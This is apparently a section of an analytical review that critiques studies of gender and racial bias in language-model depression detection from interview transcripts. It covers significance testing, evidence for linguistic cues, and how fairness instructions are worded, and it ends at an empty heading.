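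The number could be even smaller if the test set was fixed. Junias and colleagues write in one place that the model labeled the "remaining participants" after they had chosen the examples, and in another that they used a "consistent held-out test set," which would contain fewer people. That set was probably not the official one, because Hu and colleagues counted 7 depressed women out of 24 and 7 depressed men out of 23 in the official set, and those shares (29% and 30%) do not fit the precision figures.

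### What the significance tests compare

Junias and colleagues write that the difference in TPR between women and men was statistically significant with the unguided and guided prompts but not with the ethically framed one, and they treat this as evidence that the fairness instruction worked. In their table, however, the p-values with one example are 0.070 for the unguided prompt, 0.088 for the guided one and 0.377 for the ethically framed one, all above the usual threshold of 0.05. The first two would count as significant only with a looser threshold, such as 0.10, or a one-sided test.

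Even if they had been significant, a loss of significance would not show that the gap had changed. Junias and colleagues would have had to test the change itself. The change was 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.05 by a rough calculation that uses their published standard deviations and treats the runs as independent. The choice of examples could easily produce a difference of that size.

A more serious problem with all of these tests is that a researcher could make any gap significant by running the model more often. Each test compares 20 results for women with 20 for men, and each result is an average over one run. The runs use different examples but largely the same people. With 80 runs instead of 20 and the same averages and spread, the p-value for the unguided prompt would fall from 0.070 to below 0.001 with no new participants. A small p-value here means that GPT-4o-mini would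 probably show the same gap on these interviews if someone drew new examples, but it is weak evidence of a gap for other women and men.

Treating people, rather than runs, as the unit of analysis gives much wider margins. For the unguided prompt with one example, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the TPR gap runs from −0.18 to 0.32, so the model might detect depression better in either gender. Women's advantage in balanced accuracy, 0.79 against 0.69, has a p-value below 0.001 in the paper, but its interval across people runs from about −0.05 to 0.25. These intervals are rough and probably a little too wide, because averaging over 20 runs removes some of the noise. The tests by race have the same weakness, since they also treat runs as the unit, with 20 for each of three groups.

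Rankings from small test sets have been unreliable on similar data. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) ranked 96 classifiers on E-DAIC, an extended version of the same interviews. It ranked them once on the official test set of 56 people and once by cross-validation, repeatedly training on some of the other 219 participants and testing on the rest. The winner on the official test set came 41st in cross-validation, and the cross-validation winner came 20th on the official test set. The official winner stayed first in only 32.3% of 4,000 random resamples of the test participants.

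They conclude that differences of a few points mean little unless researchers resample the participants or repeat the comparison on several splits of the data. For the three prompts, the natural approach is to resample participants and recalculate the change in the gap each time, using each person's answers under the two prompts being compared. Much of the noise would cancel because the same people are tested under both prompts, so the result might be clearer than the intervals above suggest. This calculation requires the model's answers for each participant, not just group averages.

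### The missing fourth prompt

The three prompts cover three of the four possible combinations of a cue list and a fairness instruction:

| | No fairness instruction | Fairness instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No cue list | Unguided | Not tested |
| Cue list | Guided | Ethically framed |

None of the three prompts included the fairness instruction without the cue list, so the instruction's effect on its own is unknown. With one example, adding the instruction to the cue list reduced the TPR gap by 0.02. If adding it to the unguided prompt also reduced the gap from 0.07 to 0.03, a developer could leave out the cue list and avoid the risk of the false positives that the list produced with five examples. If the instruction had no effect alone, its small benefit in the ethically framed prompt would depend on the cue list, perhaps because the instruction tells the model to rely on those cues. The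 instruction alone might also increase the gap.

Young and Matthews tested a fairness instruction without a cue list, though for emergency triage rather than depression. Their instruction told the model to consider only clinical severity and not to let demographics influence its judgment. For Gemini-3-Flash, the flip rate when the patient's gender and first name changed was 11.7% both with and without the instruction. With the instruction, the rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral-Small-3.2 and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model from the generation after GPT-4o-mini. These results make it unsafe to assume that a fairness instruction is harmless on its own, although a flip rate is not a TPR gap and triage notes are much shorter than interviews.

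### Other models and other interviews

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the three-prompt comparison on a 2026 model. Studies with other models or other interviews have used ordinary prompts to compare groups, and their results differ from those of Junias and colleagues on which group the models serve worse.

Spitale, Cheong and Gunes (2024), in *Underneath the Numbers*, tested GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Bard on DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC in late 2023 and often found better classification scores for men. They asked for a severity score from 0 to 24 instead of a yes-or-no answer. They also had to split long interviews because Bard accepted only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. These models are long out of date, and either difference in method could have affected the gender gap.

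The study closest to a replication is *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, which used 555 interviews about stressful experiences and compared the models' answers with diagnoses from structured clinical interviews. Its prompt for depression contained no examples, no cue list and no fairness instruction. It asked for a short explanation before the answer. All five models were more accurate for men:

| Model | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women |
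|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA 3 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Junias and colleagues used GPT-4o Mini, and their results imply the opposite pattern, with an accuracy of roughly 0.78 for women and 0.66 for men. The direction of the racial gap also differs. On the 555 interviews, GPT-4o Mini's accuracy for depression was 0.76 for white participants and 0.68 for everyone else, but on DAIC-WOZ its balanced accuracy was highest for African American participants.

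Accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison because only 14.6% of the 555 participants had major depression, so a model that flagged nobody would have scored 0.85. If a smaller share of the men were depressed, accuracy could be higher for men simply because more of them were easy to classify correctly as not depressed. The study's main comparison does not report missed cases and false positives by gender, so it does not show whether the models missed more depressed women.

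Differences between the interviews may also explain the reversal. The DAIC-WOZ interview, in which Ellie asks the questions, was designed to help diagnose distress. Interviewers in the newer study did not ask directly about psychiatric symptoms, so participants had to bring them up themselves. If women and men do that differently, the gap could change direction even with the same model. A fairness instruction that narrowed the gap in one kind of interview would need to be tested again in the other.

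## Adding a list of linguistic cues

Each of the five cues in the guided prompt is a claim about how depressed people talk. Researchers have measured the effect for two of them, first-person pronouns and negative emotion words, and found it mostly small. There is less evidence on the other three, and some of it contradicts the prompt. Even a cue that works on average may describe some groups better than others.

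### The evidence for each cue

Most of the measurements come from programs that count words, and researchers report them as Cohen's d or Pearson's r. Cohen's d is the difference in word use between the average depressed person and the average healthy person, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Pearson's r measures how closely word use follows symptom severity, and 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

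Three research syntheses cover the first two cues. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) combined published and unpublished correlations. *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (Tackman and colleagues, 2019) pooled data from six laboratories in two countries. *Linguistic features in depression* (Tølbøll, 2019) also covered emotion words.

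| Cue | Source | Evidence | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person singular pronouns | Edwards and Holtzman | 21 correlations, 3,758 people | r = 0.13 (0.10 to 0.16) |
| | Tackman and colleagues | 4,754 people | r = 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
| | Tølbøll | 12 studies of severity | r = 0.19 (0.10 to 0.27) |
| | Tølbøll | 10 studies of depressed and healthy people | d = 0.44 (0.30 to 0.59) |
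| Negative emotion words | Tølbøll | 7 studies of severity | r = 0.12 (0.04 to 0.20) |
| | Tølbøll | 6 studies of depressed and healthy people | d = 0.72 (0.32 to 1.13) |

The link between depression and "I" is real but weak. A correlation of 0.13 means that pronoun use accounts for less than 2% of the variation in symptom scores. The d of 0.44 is more impressive, but if use of "I" follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a randomly chosen depressed person would use it more than a randomly chosen healthy person only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Under the same assumption, a classifier that relied on this cue, with a cutoff halfway between the two averages, would catch 59% of depressed people and wrongly flag 41% of the others.

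Tackman and colleagues also found limits that the guided prompt omits. Possessives showed no effect, although the prompt gives "my" as an example. The effect disappeared when people communicated about impersonal subjects. It also shrank substantially after the researchers controlled for negative emotionality, a general tendency toward distress, so they regard "I" as a sign of distress more than of depression. An anxious person who is not depressed may therefore show the same cue. Similarly, in *Head versus heart*, a study of Facebook posts, 27 of the 31 word categories that correlated with loneliness also correlated with depression.

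The d of 0.72 for negative emotion words is probably too high. Tølbøll found signs of publication bias, and the six studies' results varied more than chance would explain. The guided prompt also leaves out positive emotion words, which depressed people used less often (d = −0.38). Use of these words correlated with severity (r = −0.21) at least as strongly as the two cues in the table did.

Both cues depend on what the person is talking about. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, asked students to recall good and bad memories. Those with depressive symptoms used more negative words for both kinds of memory, but more first-person pronouns only for the bad ones. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* found links between language and symptoms in people's negative life stories but not in their positive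 ones. If a model applies the cues to a whole interview, its classification may therefore depend partly on which questions the interviewer asked.

"Verbosity and repetition" combines two claims that need separate evidence. *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, a review of earlier reviews, supports the claim about repetition, reporting that depressed people's language is often repetitive, unclear and incoherent. But it also reports that they tend to talk or write less, particularly on social media, though some studies disagree. A model that follows the prompt could count a long, lively answer as a sign of depression and miss depression in someone who barely speaks.

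Junias and colleagues cite earlier work on greater abstraction for the abstract style cue but give no effect size. Their wording is also hard to apply because they contrast "abstract/descriptive" with "analytical/concrete," yet a detailed description of a bad day is both descriptive and concrete. They also don't specify in the published template which side counts toward depression.

The preference for past or continuous tense has the least support in the paper. The introduction cites research on pronouns, emotion words, abstraction and repetition, but not on tense, and the paper gives no effect size for tense. Tense also depends heavily on the question asked. Someone describing their childhood will use the past tense whether or not they are depressed.

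The guided prompt omits absolutist words such as "always" and "totally," a cue that the paper's introduction mentions. *In an absolute state* (Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone, 2018) measured how often 19 such words appeared in 63 internet forums with more than 6,400 members. The words were more common in forums on anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts than in control forums on topics such as asthma, cancer and parenting (d > 3.14).

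That figure is very large, but it doesn't show that absolutist words could identify a depressed individual, because the comparison was between forums and averaging over many members probably removed most of the variation between people. The researchers also had little information about who the members were. Absolutist words were also elevated in forums for people who felt they had recovered, so the cue might flag people who are no longer ill.

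### Whose language the cues describe

Edwards and Holtzman concluded that first-person pronouns appear to be a useful marker "across demographic lines." They found no difference by gender, and Tackman and colleagues later found little, but these findings do not extend to race.

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) studied the Facebook posts of 868 English speakers in the United States who had completed the PHQ-9. Half were Black and half were white, and the two groups were matched on age and gender. Use of "I" rose with the severity of depression among white participants but not among Black participants, who used "I" more overall. Its use varied about as much from person to person in both groups, so a lack of variation among Black participants does not explain the result.

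Some negative emotion language followed the same pattern. Rai and colleagues grouped words that tend to occur together into topics, and 23 negative topics correlated with depression across the whole sample. For five of them, including self-criticism, worthlessness and despair, the correlation held only for white participants. They found no significant difference by race for the other 18, but that doesn't show that those topics work equally well for both groups.

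They then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from the posts, using similar amounts of text from each group. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores for models based on words, word categories and topics.

| Training data | Tested on white participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

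Training on Black participants' own posts, the usual remedy when a model performs badly for one group, did not help. The features themselves seem to carry little information for this group. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black participants' language, or may show in features they did not measure, such as tone of voice or rate of speech. They studied only two racial groups, and they used only Facebook posts, so the results may not apply to interviews.

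If the pattern did carry over, a model that judged every speaker's use of "I" by the same standard under a guided prompt would flag more Black people, whether or not they were depressed. Both their TPR and their FPR would rise, and the effect would be easy to miss because the higher TPR could look like a success.

The DAIC-WOZ results do not clearly show this. GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy was highest for African American participants, and with one example the cue list did not change it. Perhaps the model relied more on what people said about their lives than on their pronouns. But only nine of the African American participants had depression, too few to settle the question.

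The pronoun cue also depends on the language people speak. Turkish speakers often leave out "I" because the verb ending can show it. *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents* found no link between first-person words and depression scores in Turkish. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found none in Korean, where speakers also drop pronouns. However, all its participants had bipolar disorder, which may have weakened the cue. In *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis*, first-person pronouns were not important to the model, but the Chinese students who recalled bad memories did show the effect. A developer who translates the guided prompt therefore can't assume that the cue still works.

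*Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025) compared English, Spanish and Dutch. Participants in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam talked about something they were looking forward to in the next week, in answers averaging about 30 words. The researchers passed the transcripts through seven older models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA, and trained a small classifier on the output to separate people with PHQ-8 scores of 10 or more from the rest. The study shows how well language patterns carry over between groups, but it did not use prompts and so did not test a cue list.

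Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.44 to 0.76. Perez-Toro and colleagues report that models generally did best in English, but this result depends on how the researchers selected the data. When they balanced only the number of people with high and low scores, six of the seven models did better in Spanish than in English. When they also balanced age and gender, the averages were 0.58 for English, 0.57 for Spanish and 0.55 for Dutch. Each test used only about 31 recordings, so these differences are weak evidence that the models do better in one language than another.

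Age had a larger effect than gender in this study. Balancing the data by gender alone did not significantly change any model's performance. But MentalBERT's performance differed by about 20 percentage points between women and men. The researchers link this gap to the model's training on posts from Reddit, where most users are men.

Even if a cue is linked to depression equally strongly in women and men, one gender may use it more. In *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service*, young people who used more first-person singular pronouns were more likely to have psychiatric symptoms, but female users used these pronouns more than male users. More generally, women tend to use more words about psychological and social processes, and men more words about objects and impersonal subjects. Most of these differences are small, but they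 are larger when people can speak freely, as in an open-ended interview.

### How a cue creates unequal errors

Suppose, using invented figures, that a cue appears in the speech of 60% of depressed women, 45% of other women, 45% of depressed men, and 30% of other men. A classifier flags anyone who shows the cue.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| FPR | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Missed, per 100 depressed people | 40 | 55 |
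| Wrongly flagged, per 100 other people | 45 | 30 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.575 | 0.575 |

Among both women and men, the share who use the cue is 15 percentage points higher for depressed people than for others, so the cue is equally informative for both groups. But because women use it more than men, the classifier misses more of the depressed men and wrongly flags more of the women who are well, even though neither the prompt nor the rule mentions gender.

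Telling the model to treat everyone equally would not change this, because the model already applies the same rule to everyone. A counterfactual test would not detect the problem either, because swapping "woman" for "man" leaves the cue in place, so the flip rate would be zero.

To equalize the error rates, the model would have to require stronger evidence for women than for men. This adjustment depends on the speaker's gender and on how often each gender uses the cue. The fairness instruction provides neither, and a model could reasonably interpret it as forbidding the adjustment. Some people would also object to the adjustment because, without it, a flag would indicate nearly the same probability of depression for both genders. If 30% of each gender were depressed, 36% of the flagged women and 39% of the flagged men would have depression.

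The instruction to base predictions "only on linguistic and behavioral cues" can make the gap larger. Suppose that the model bases a share w of its decisions on this cue and the rest on what people say about their symptoms, and that the symptom statements give equal error rates for women and men. The gap in TPR is then

TPR gap = w × (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.15w

The gap in FPR is the same. Each gap is 3 percentage points if the cue decides a fifth of cases, and 15 if it decides all of them. The guided prompt has just listed five features of style, so a model may take "linguistic cues" to mean only those, even though a statement such as "I haven't slept properly in weeks" is also language.

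Without that clause, a model might rate women as more depressed because depression is more common among women, or might infer a speaker's race from a name or dialect and rely on a stereotype. The clause could reduce this kind of bias while increasing the kind that comes from the cues. Junias and colleagues did not test the clause separately, so we can't tell from their results which effect was larger.

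### Weak, group-specific and stereotyped cues

A cue can fail in three ways, and each needs a different response. A weak cue barely distinguishes depressed people from others in any group. A group-specific cue works in some groups but not others, as the word "I" did in the Facebook study. A stereotype associates depression with a way of speaking that is unrelated to it in every group. If one community speaks that way more often, the cue identifies members of that community instead of people who are ill.

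A developer can tell these apart by measuring how often the cue appears among people with and without depression in each group. The percentages below are invented.

| Fault | Group A: depressed / others | Group B: depressed / others | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 52% / 48% | 52% / 48% | Drop it, or find a stronger cue |
| Group-specific | 60% / 40% | 50% / 50% | Drop it for mixed populations and look for cues that work in group B |
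| Stereotype | 20% / 20% | 60% / 60% | Remove it and check whether the model still uses it |

Even a weak cue can do harm, because a model may give weight to any feature the prompt lists. With five examples, for instance, adding the cue list led GPT-4o-mini to flag about two-thirds of everyone.

Junias and colleagues describe two errors that show how hard it is to tell from a single case what went wrong. Both came from their fine-tuned MentalRoBERTa model, which had no cue list, not from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suggest possible explanations but did not test them.

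In the first case, the model wrongly labeled a male participant as depressed. He had spoken in religious terms about "how evil the world is" and described feeling "a little nervous, scared." "Evil" and "scared" are negative words, so the model may have applied a weak cue without regard to context. The error could also reflect a stereotype, if the model treats religious speech as a sign of illness. But the Korean study of bipolar disorder found that people with depression used more words about religion, so the link may be real in some populations, which would make the cue group-specific.

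The other error involved a Hispanic participant who used informal phrases such as "normal kid stuff" and vague ones such as "I don't even know." Informality is not one of the five cues, and Junias and colleagues cite no evidence that it indicates depression. If the model had learned to associate casual speech with illness, it would be stereotyping everyone who talks that way. Vagueness is harder to classify because reviews describe depressed people's language as unclear, but vagueness is also common in casual conversation and among people speaking a second language.

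Measuring a cue in each group takes far more data than DAIC-WOZ contains. The dataset includes only 23 depressed women, so an estimate of the 15-point difference in the invented example would have a margin of error of more than 20 points. A researcher would need about 170 people with depression and 170 without it in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

### Revising the list or replacing it with symptoms

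The main argument for a cue list is that people can read and change it. A model with an unguided prompt also relies on patterns in language, but it learned them in training and they are hard to inspect. With a written list, a clinician can object to "verbosity," and a developer can delete that line, run the same interviews again and see whose labels change. But the list is only a partial guide to what the model does, because the model may ignore a listed cue or keep using one the developer has removed.

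The evidence supports cutting most of the current list. There is too little evidence for verbosity, abstract style and tense. The effect of pronouns is well measured but small, and it may not hold for Black speakers or in languages that drop pronouns. Negative emotion words are more useful if the prompt limits them to the speaker's own recent feelings, excluding remarks about the state of the world.

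A developer could also replace the style cues with symptoms. A criteria-based prompt asks whether the person describes the problems that define the condition, such as the items of the PHQ-9. It might read:

"For each item below, quote any words in which the speaker describes this problem in their own life during the last two weeks. Then mark the item as present, absent or not discussed."

A list of the questionnaire items would follow. Symptoms are more directly connected to the label than pronouns are, because the questionnaire asks about symptoms. The quotations let a clinician check each answer, and the "not discussed" option keeps the model from assuming that a symptom is absent because nobody mentioned it.

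In *Exploring The Potential of Large Language Models for Assisting with Mental Health*, Roy, Surana and colleagues (2025) tested prompts of this kind by asking models to find the passages in social media posts that matched each PHQ-9 symptom. Accuracy was 0.94 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.93 for GPT-3.5, 0.92 for Mixtral 8x7B and 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B.

These scores probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers created the reference answers by having GPT-4o mark the posts and keeping only the output that clinicians agreed with. This may have removed the hardest cases, and it favors models that respond like GPT-4o. The released set of GPT-4o answers covers only 40 posts.

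Some of the results also appear to be wrong. For GPT-4o-mini, the paper reports a precision of 0.96, a recall (another name for TPR) of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines precision and recall, and those two values give 0.97. The two open models have the same four scores for depression as for anxiety, which suggests a copying mistake.

More importantly for fairness, Roy and colleagues did not compare results by gender or race. They measured whether a model could find symptoms in a post, but a model can do that well and still misjudge whether the writer has depression.

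Spitale and colleagues did compare results by gender, using a prompt only partly based on criteria. They asked the model for a PHQ-8 score and explained what each range means (10 to 14 is moderate, for example), but did not ask it to go through the symptoms. They tested three versions of the prompt. The baseline left gender out, the "explicit" version added a sentence such as "Consider that the participant is a female," and the "implicit" version included the gender in the description of each score range.

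The study divided the true positive rate (TPR) for women by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and it treated ratios from 0.80 to 1.20 as acceptable. With the baseline prompt, all the ratios on DAIC-WOZ were acceptable, at 0.94 for Bard, 1.05 for LLaMA 2 and 1.08 for GPT-3.5. On E-DAIC, GPT-3.5 had a ratio of 1.27, so it detected depression in a larger share of the women who had it than of the men who did.

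Mentioning gender had no consistent effect. On DAIC-WOZ, GPT-3.5 flagged women 1.15 times as often as men with the baseline prompt, 1.38 times as often with the explicit version and 0.67 times as often with the implicit one. The explicit and implicit prompts contain the same information, but the direction of the difference reversed. On E-DAIC, the baseline ratio was 16.28, which is hard to reconcile with a TPR ratio of 1.27, though a ratio can become very large when a model flags almost no men. These models date from 2023, and a newer one might respond differently.

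Replacing cues with symptoms may also change which kind of error is more common. A prompt that counts only reported symptoms might avoid some of the cue list's false alarms, but it could miss people who hide or play down their symptoms. If one group is less willing to talk about low mood, for example because of stigma, most of the missed cases would be in that group.

Neither Roy and colleagues nor Spitale and colleagues compared a symptom list with a list of style cues, so it is unclear which produces smaller gaps between groups. A developer can test this by giving the same model the same interviews with each list and comparing TPR and FPR in each group.

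## Wording the fairness instruction

The ethically framed prompt combined a request for equal treatment, a warning about stereotypes and an order to use only the cues. Other researchers have tested narrower wordings. In most of their tests, the prompt labels the person's demographic group, for example by describing a post as "from a Black female youth," and the instruction is meant to stop the model from reacting to that label. An interview transcript usually has no such label, only the person's way of speaking, so wordings that work in these tests may not help with interviews.

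Most of the wordings come from two studies. Wang and colleagues wrote theirs for mental-health posts. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) contains wordings for decisions such as approving a loan or issuing a visa.

| Wording | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." | Tamkin and colleagues |
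| Order to ignore identity | Judge the post while "disregarding any contextual demographic information." | Wang and colleagues |
| Legal warning | Discrimination "will cause negative legal ramifications for us." | Tamkin and colleagues |
| Imagined identity | Consider "how the diagnosis might change if the user were female instead of male." | Wang and colleagues |
| Role-play | Respond "as if you were a middle-aged female doctor from Nigeria." | Wang and colleagues |
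| Check and revise | "If biases are identified, adjust your diagnosis accordingly." | Wang and colleagues |

A fairness principle gives the model a goal but no method. An instruction to ignore identity is more specific, but it is most useful when the prompt contains an identity label. Imagined identity and role-play can both introduce identity into a prompt that did not mention it, and role-play also requires the developer to decide which doctor the model should imitate.

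A check-and-revise instruction needs a first answer to check. One way to get it is to send two messages. In one method from *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), the first message is the question and the second is "Remove bias from your answer."

### Fairness prompts on mental-health posts

The main evidence in favor of fairness instructions on mental-health tasks comes from Wang and colleagues. They tested ten language models on eight datasets. One contains the emails from cancer patients, labeled for depression. The others contain social media posts or short messages, labeled for stress, causes of stress, suicide risk, type of disorder, causes of mental-health problems, interpersonal risk factors and dimensions of wellness.

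Most of this data does not show who wrote the text, so the researchers added 60 identity labels: 2 genders, 5 races, 5 religions, 15 nationalities, 5 sexualities, 4 age groups and 24 combinations such as "Muslim Saudi Arabian male." To limit costs, they sampled 200 texts from most datasets and paired each text with every label, making 12,000 prompts per dataset. The correct answer for a text is the same whatever the label, so differences in error rates between labels show how the label affects the model's answers.

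They then tried four fairness prompts with three models on the stress, interpersonal risk and wellness datasets. Each cell below gives the F1 score, then the disparity score, which is lower when error rates vary less between labels. The reference rows come from prompts without a fairness instruction.

| Dataset | Prompt | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Reference | 69.4 / 50.0 | 72.5 / 45.7 | 78.1 / 38.2 |
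| | Ignore identity | 70.8 / 47.6 | 73.4 / 43.5 | 79.8 / 35.4 |
| | Imagined identity | 69.2 / 48.5 | 72.3 / 44.8 | 79.4 / 33.8 |
| | Role-play | 69.5 / 45.1 | 72.8 / 44.1 | 80.4 / 36.2 |
| | Check and revise | 70.1 / 42.3 | 72.2 / 42.1 | 78.7 / 31.6 |
| Interpersonal risk | Reference | 43.8 / 47.9 | 54.8 / 42.1 | 63.7 / 32.4 |
| | Ignore identity | 45.7 / 46.3 | 56.1 / 40.7 | 65.3 / 30.3 |
| | Imagined identity | 43.2 / 45.4 | 54.5 / 39.1 | 63.9 / 30.8 |
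| | Role-play | 43.9 / 44.7 | 54.9 / 40.2 | 64.6 / 29.5 |
| | Check and revise | 44.6 / 42.1 | 55.3 / 37.4 | 64.2 / 28.2 |
| Wellness | Reference | 71.2 / 41.2 | 75.6 / 30.3 | 79.8 / 25.2 |
| | Ignore identity | 72.6 / 39.6 | 75.8 / 28.2 | 81.5 / 23.3 |
| | Imagined identity | 71.8 / 37.9 | 75.3 / 29.2 | 79.6 / 24.8 |
| | Role-play | 72.0 / 38.7 | 76.5 / 27.6 | 80.7 / 23.9 |
| | Check and revise | 73.2 / 35.3 | 76.2 / 24.7 | 80.2 / 20.6 |

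Disparity was lower than the reference in all 36 comparisons. For GPT-4 on stress, it fell from 38.2 to 35.4 with the order to ignore identity and to 31.6 with check and revise. Check and revise gave the lowest disparity for every model on every dataset, with an average drop of 5.4 points, compared with 2.6 for role-play, 2.1 for imagined identity and 2.0 for the order to ignore identity. F1 fell in only seven comparisons, by at most 0.6.

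This consistency is the best argument for the prompts, but the reference rows make the size of the effect uncertain. Although the paper describes the fairness prompts as zero-shot, the reference figures for GPT-4 and Llama 3 on stress and interpersonal risk match the results of an earlier prompt with three worked examples. Their reference figures for wellness match the results of the earlier zero-shot prompt. In each case, the reference is the earlier prompt with the lower disparity.

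If the fairness prompts were zero-shot, comparing them with the plain zero-shot prompt makes them look better, perhaps implausibly so. GPT-4's zero-shot disparity on interpersonal risk was 37.5, so check and revise would have lowered it by 9.3 points instead of 4.2. But it would also have raised F1 from 57.8 to 64.2, a larger gain than three worked examples produced. On wellness, where the reference figures did come from a zero-shot prompt, the same instruction raised F1 by only 0.4. Perhaps the researchers added the fairness sentences to whichever prompt supplied the reference figures and kept any examples it contained.

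Those examples could themselves encourage bias. In one, part of the reason given for a post showing no stress is that the writer is "a Buddhist Chinese female" from a culture that values harmony. If the fairness prompts kept such examples, the instruction had to counteract them. If the prompts left them out, their removal could account for part of the change.

It is also unclear whether the models checked their answers. The published template puts the diagnosis, the bias check and any adjustment in a single prompt. Its output format places the label before the reasoning, so a model that follows this format writes the label before any check. The benefit may therefore come from mentioning bias rather than from revising a first answer.

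The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores. A drop of 0.4 points on 200 texts could easily be noise, and the 36 comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same texts. The researchers also chose these three datasets because their disparity scores were "unacceptable," and unusually high scores tend to fall when measured again. None of the three is labeled for depression. Nobody tested whether a fairness prompt would further lower GPT-4's disparity on the depression emails, which was already down to 10.1.

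The disparity score is also hard to interpret. Gemma 2B's score on stress is exactly 50.0. If this were the standard deviation of its error rates in percentage points, Gemma would have had to flag nearly everyone with some labels and almost no one with others, and its F1 could not have been as high as 69.4. The scores may still rank the prompts correctly, but a fall from 38.2 to 31.6 does not necessarily mean that a gap in error rates narrowed by 6.6 percentage points.

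Much of the disparity remained even with the best prompt. GPT-4's disparity on stress was 31.6, about four times the 8.0 of MentalRoBERTa, the fine-tuned model, which had a similar F1 of 77.5.

Newer models may react less to labels. *HALF* (2025) tested several on two of the eight datasets, without a fairness instruction. When the models classified causes of stress, describing the writer as a minor lowered F1 by 2.1 points for Claude 4 and 2.9 for DeepSeek V3. For two small Llama models, F1 fell by about 35 points, mainly because they refused to answer. A developer should therefore count refusals separately for each group, since a person whose text the model refuses to classify gets no result.

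### Fairness rules for classifying depression

A more direct test on depression gave worse results. In *FAIR_XAI*, Chiang, Brennan and colleagues (2026) used two small open models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision. For the E-DAIC interviews, the prompt listed each participant's gender and measurements of their face and voice. The researchers then added instructions to reason before answering and to follow four rules: use only the measurements, ignore gender and race, apply the same standard to everyone, and correct any demographic assumption before deciding.

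| 56 E-DAIC interviews | Phi, before | Phi, with rules | Qwen, before | Qwen, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.59 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Gender gap in TPR | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

With the rules, Phi found four more of the 17 depressed people but wrongly flagged 11 more of the 39 others, and the gender gap in TPR grew slightly. The paper credits the rules with "perfect equal opportunity" for Qwen, but Qwen had no TPR gap with or without them, because it flagged 55 of the 56 people with the rules and 54 without.

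Chiang and colleagues also used recordings of 11 people in sessions with a wellbeing coach. The gap in true positive rate between white and other participants grew from 0.06 to 0.47 for Qwen. For Phi, the gap fell from 0.33 to zero, but balanced accuracy dropped to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. These samples are very small, and the models have only 2 and 4 billion parameters, so a large current model might respond differently. The researchers also added the rules and the reasoning request together, so the effect of each is unknown.

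### Legal warnings on Claude 2

Tamkin and colleagues tested the legal warning on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. They used a language model to write 70 decision questions and filled each with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, making 9,450 prompts. A "yes" was always the better outcome for the person. Their discrimination score compares each group with white men aged 60:

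Score = log-odds of "yes" for the group − log-odds of "yes" for the comparison group

Here log-odds means ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a "yes." A score of 0 means no difference between the groups. If the comparison group has a 50% chance of a "yes," a score of 1 means the other group has a 73% chance.

Without an instruction, Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavored people over 60. The two most successful instructions reduced the average score to about 0.15, equivalent to a change from 50% to 54%. Claude's decisions still correlated with its original ones at about 0.92, so it had not started giving everyone the same answer. But the study can't show whether the instructions made decisions more or less accurate, because the questions have no correct answers.

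Tamkin and colleagues called these two instructions "Illegal to discriminate" and "Ignore demographics," but their content overlaps. The first says that demographics must not influence the decision and warns of legal consequences. The second also says using protected characteristics is not legal, and asks the model to imagine a profile without them. The experiment therefore does not show whether the legal language, the order to ignore identity or the imagined profile had the largest effect.

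The style of the question mattered about as much as the choice of instruction. Emotional phrasing increased the bias, while a formal bulleted list reduced it. A developer who adds a fairness instruction and reformats the case at the same time could credit the wrong change for a drop in bias.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 5 of the 70 scenarios break the original study's own assumptions and that other details in the text vary with the person's identity. Some of the measured bias may therefore reflect differences in the text, which a language model wrote, rather than Claude's reaction to race or gender.

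The bias was smaller when a name replaced the stated race and gender. That could mean that names affect the model's output less, or that the model did not link the names to the race and gender they implied. Human raters matched the names chosen for Black people to the intended race only 58% of the time.

### Telling the model to use identity

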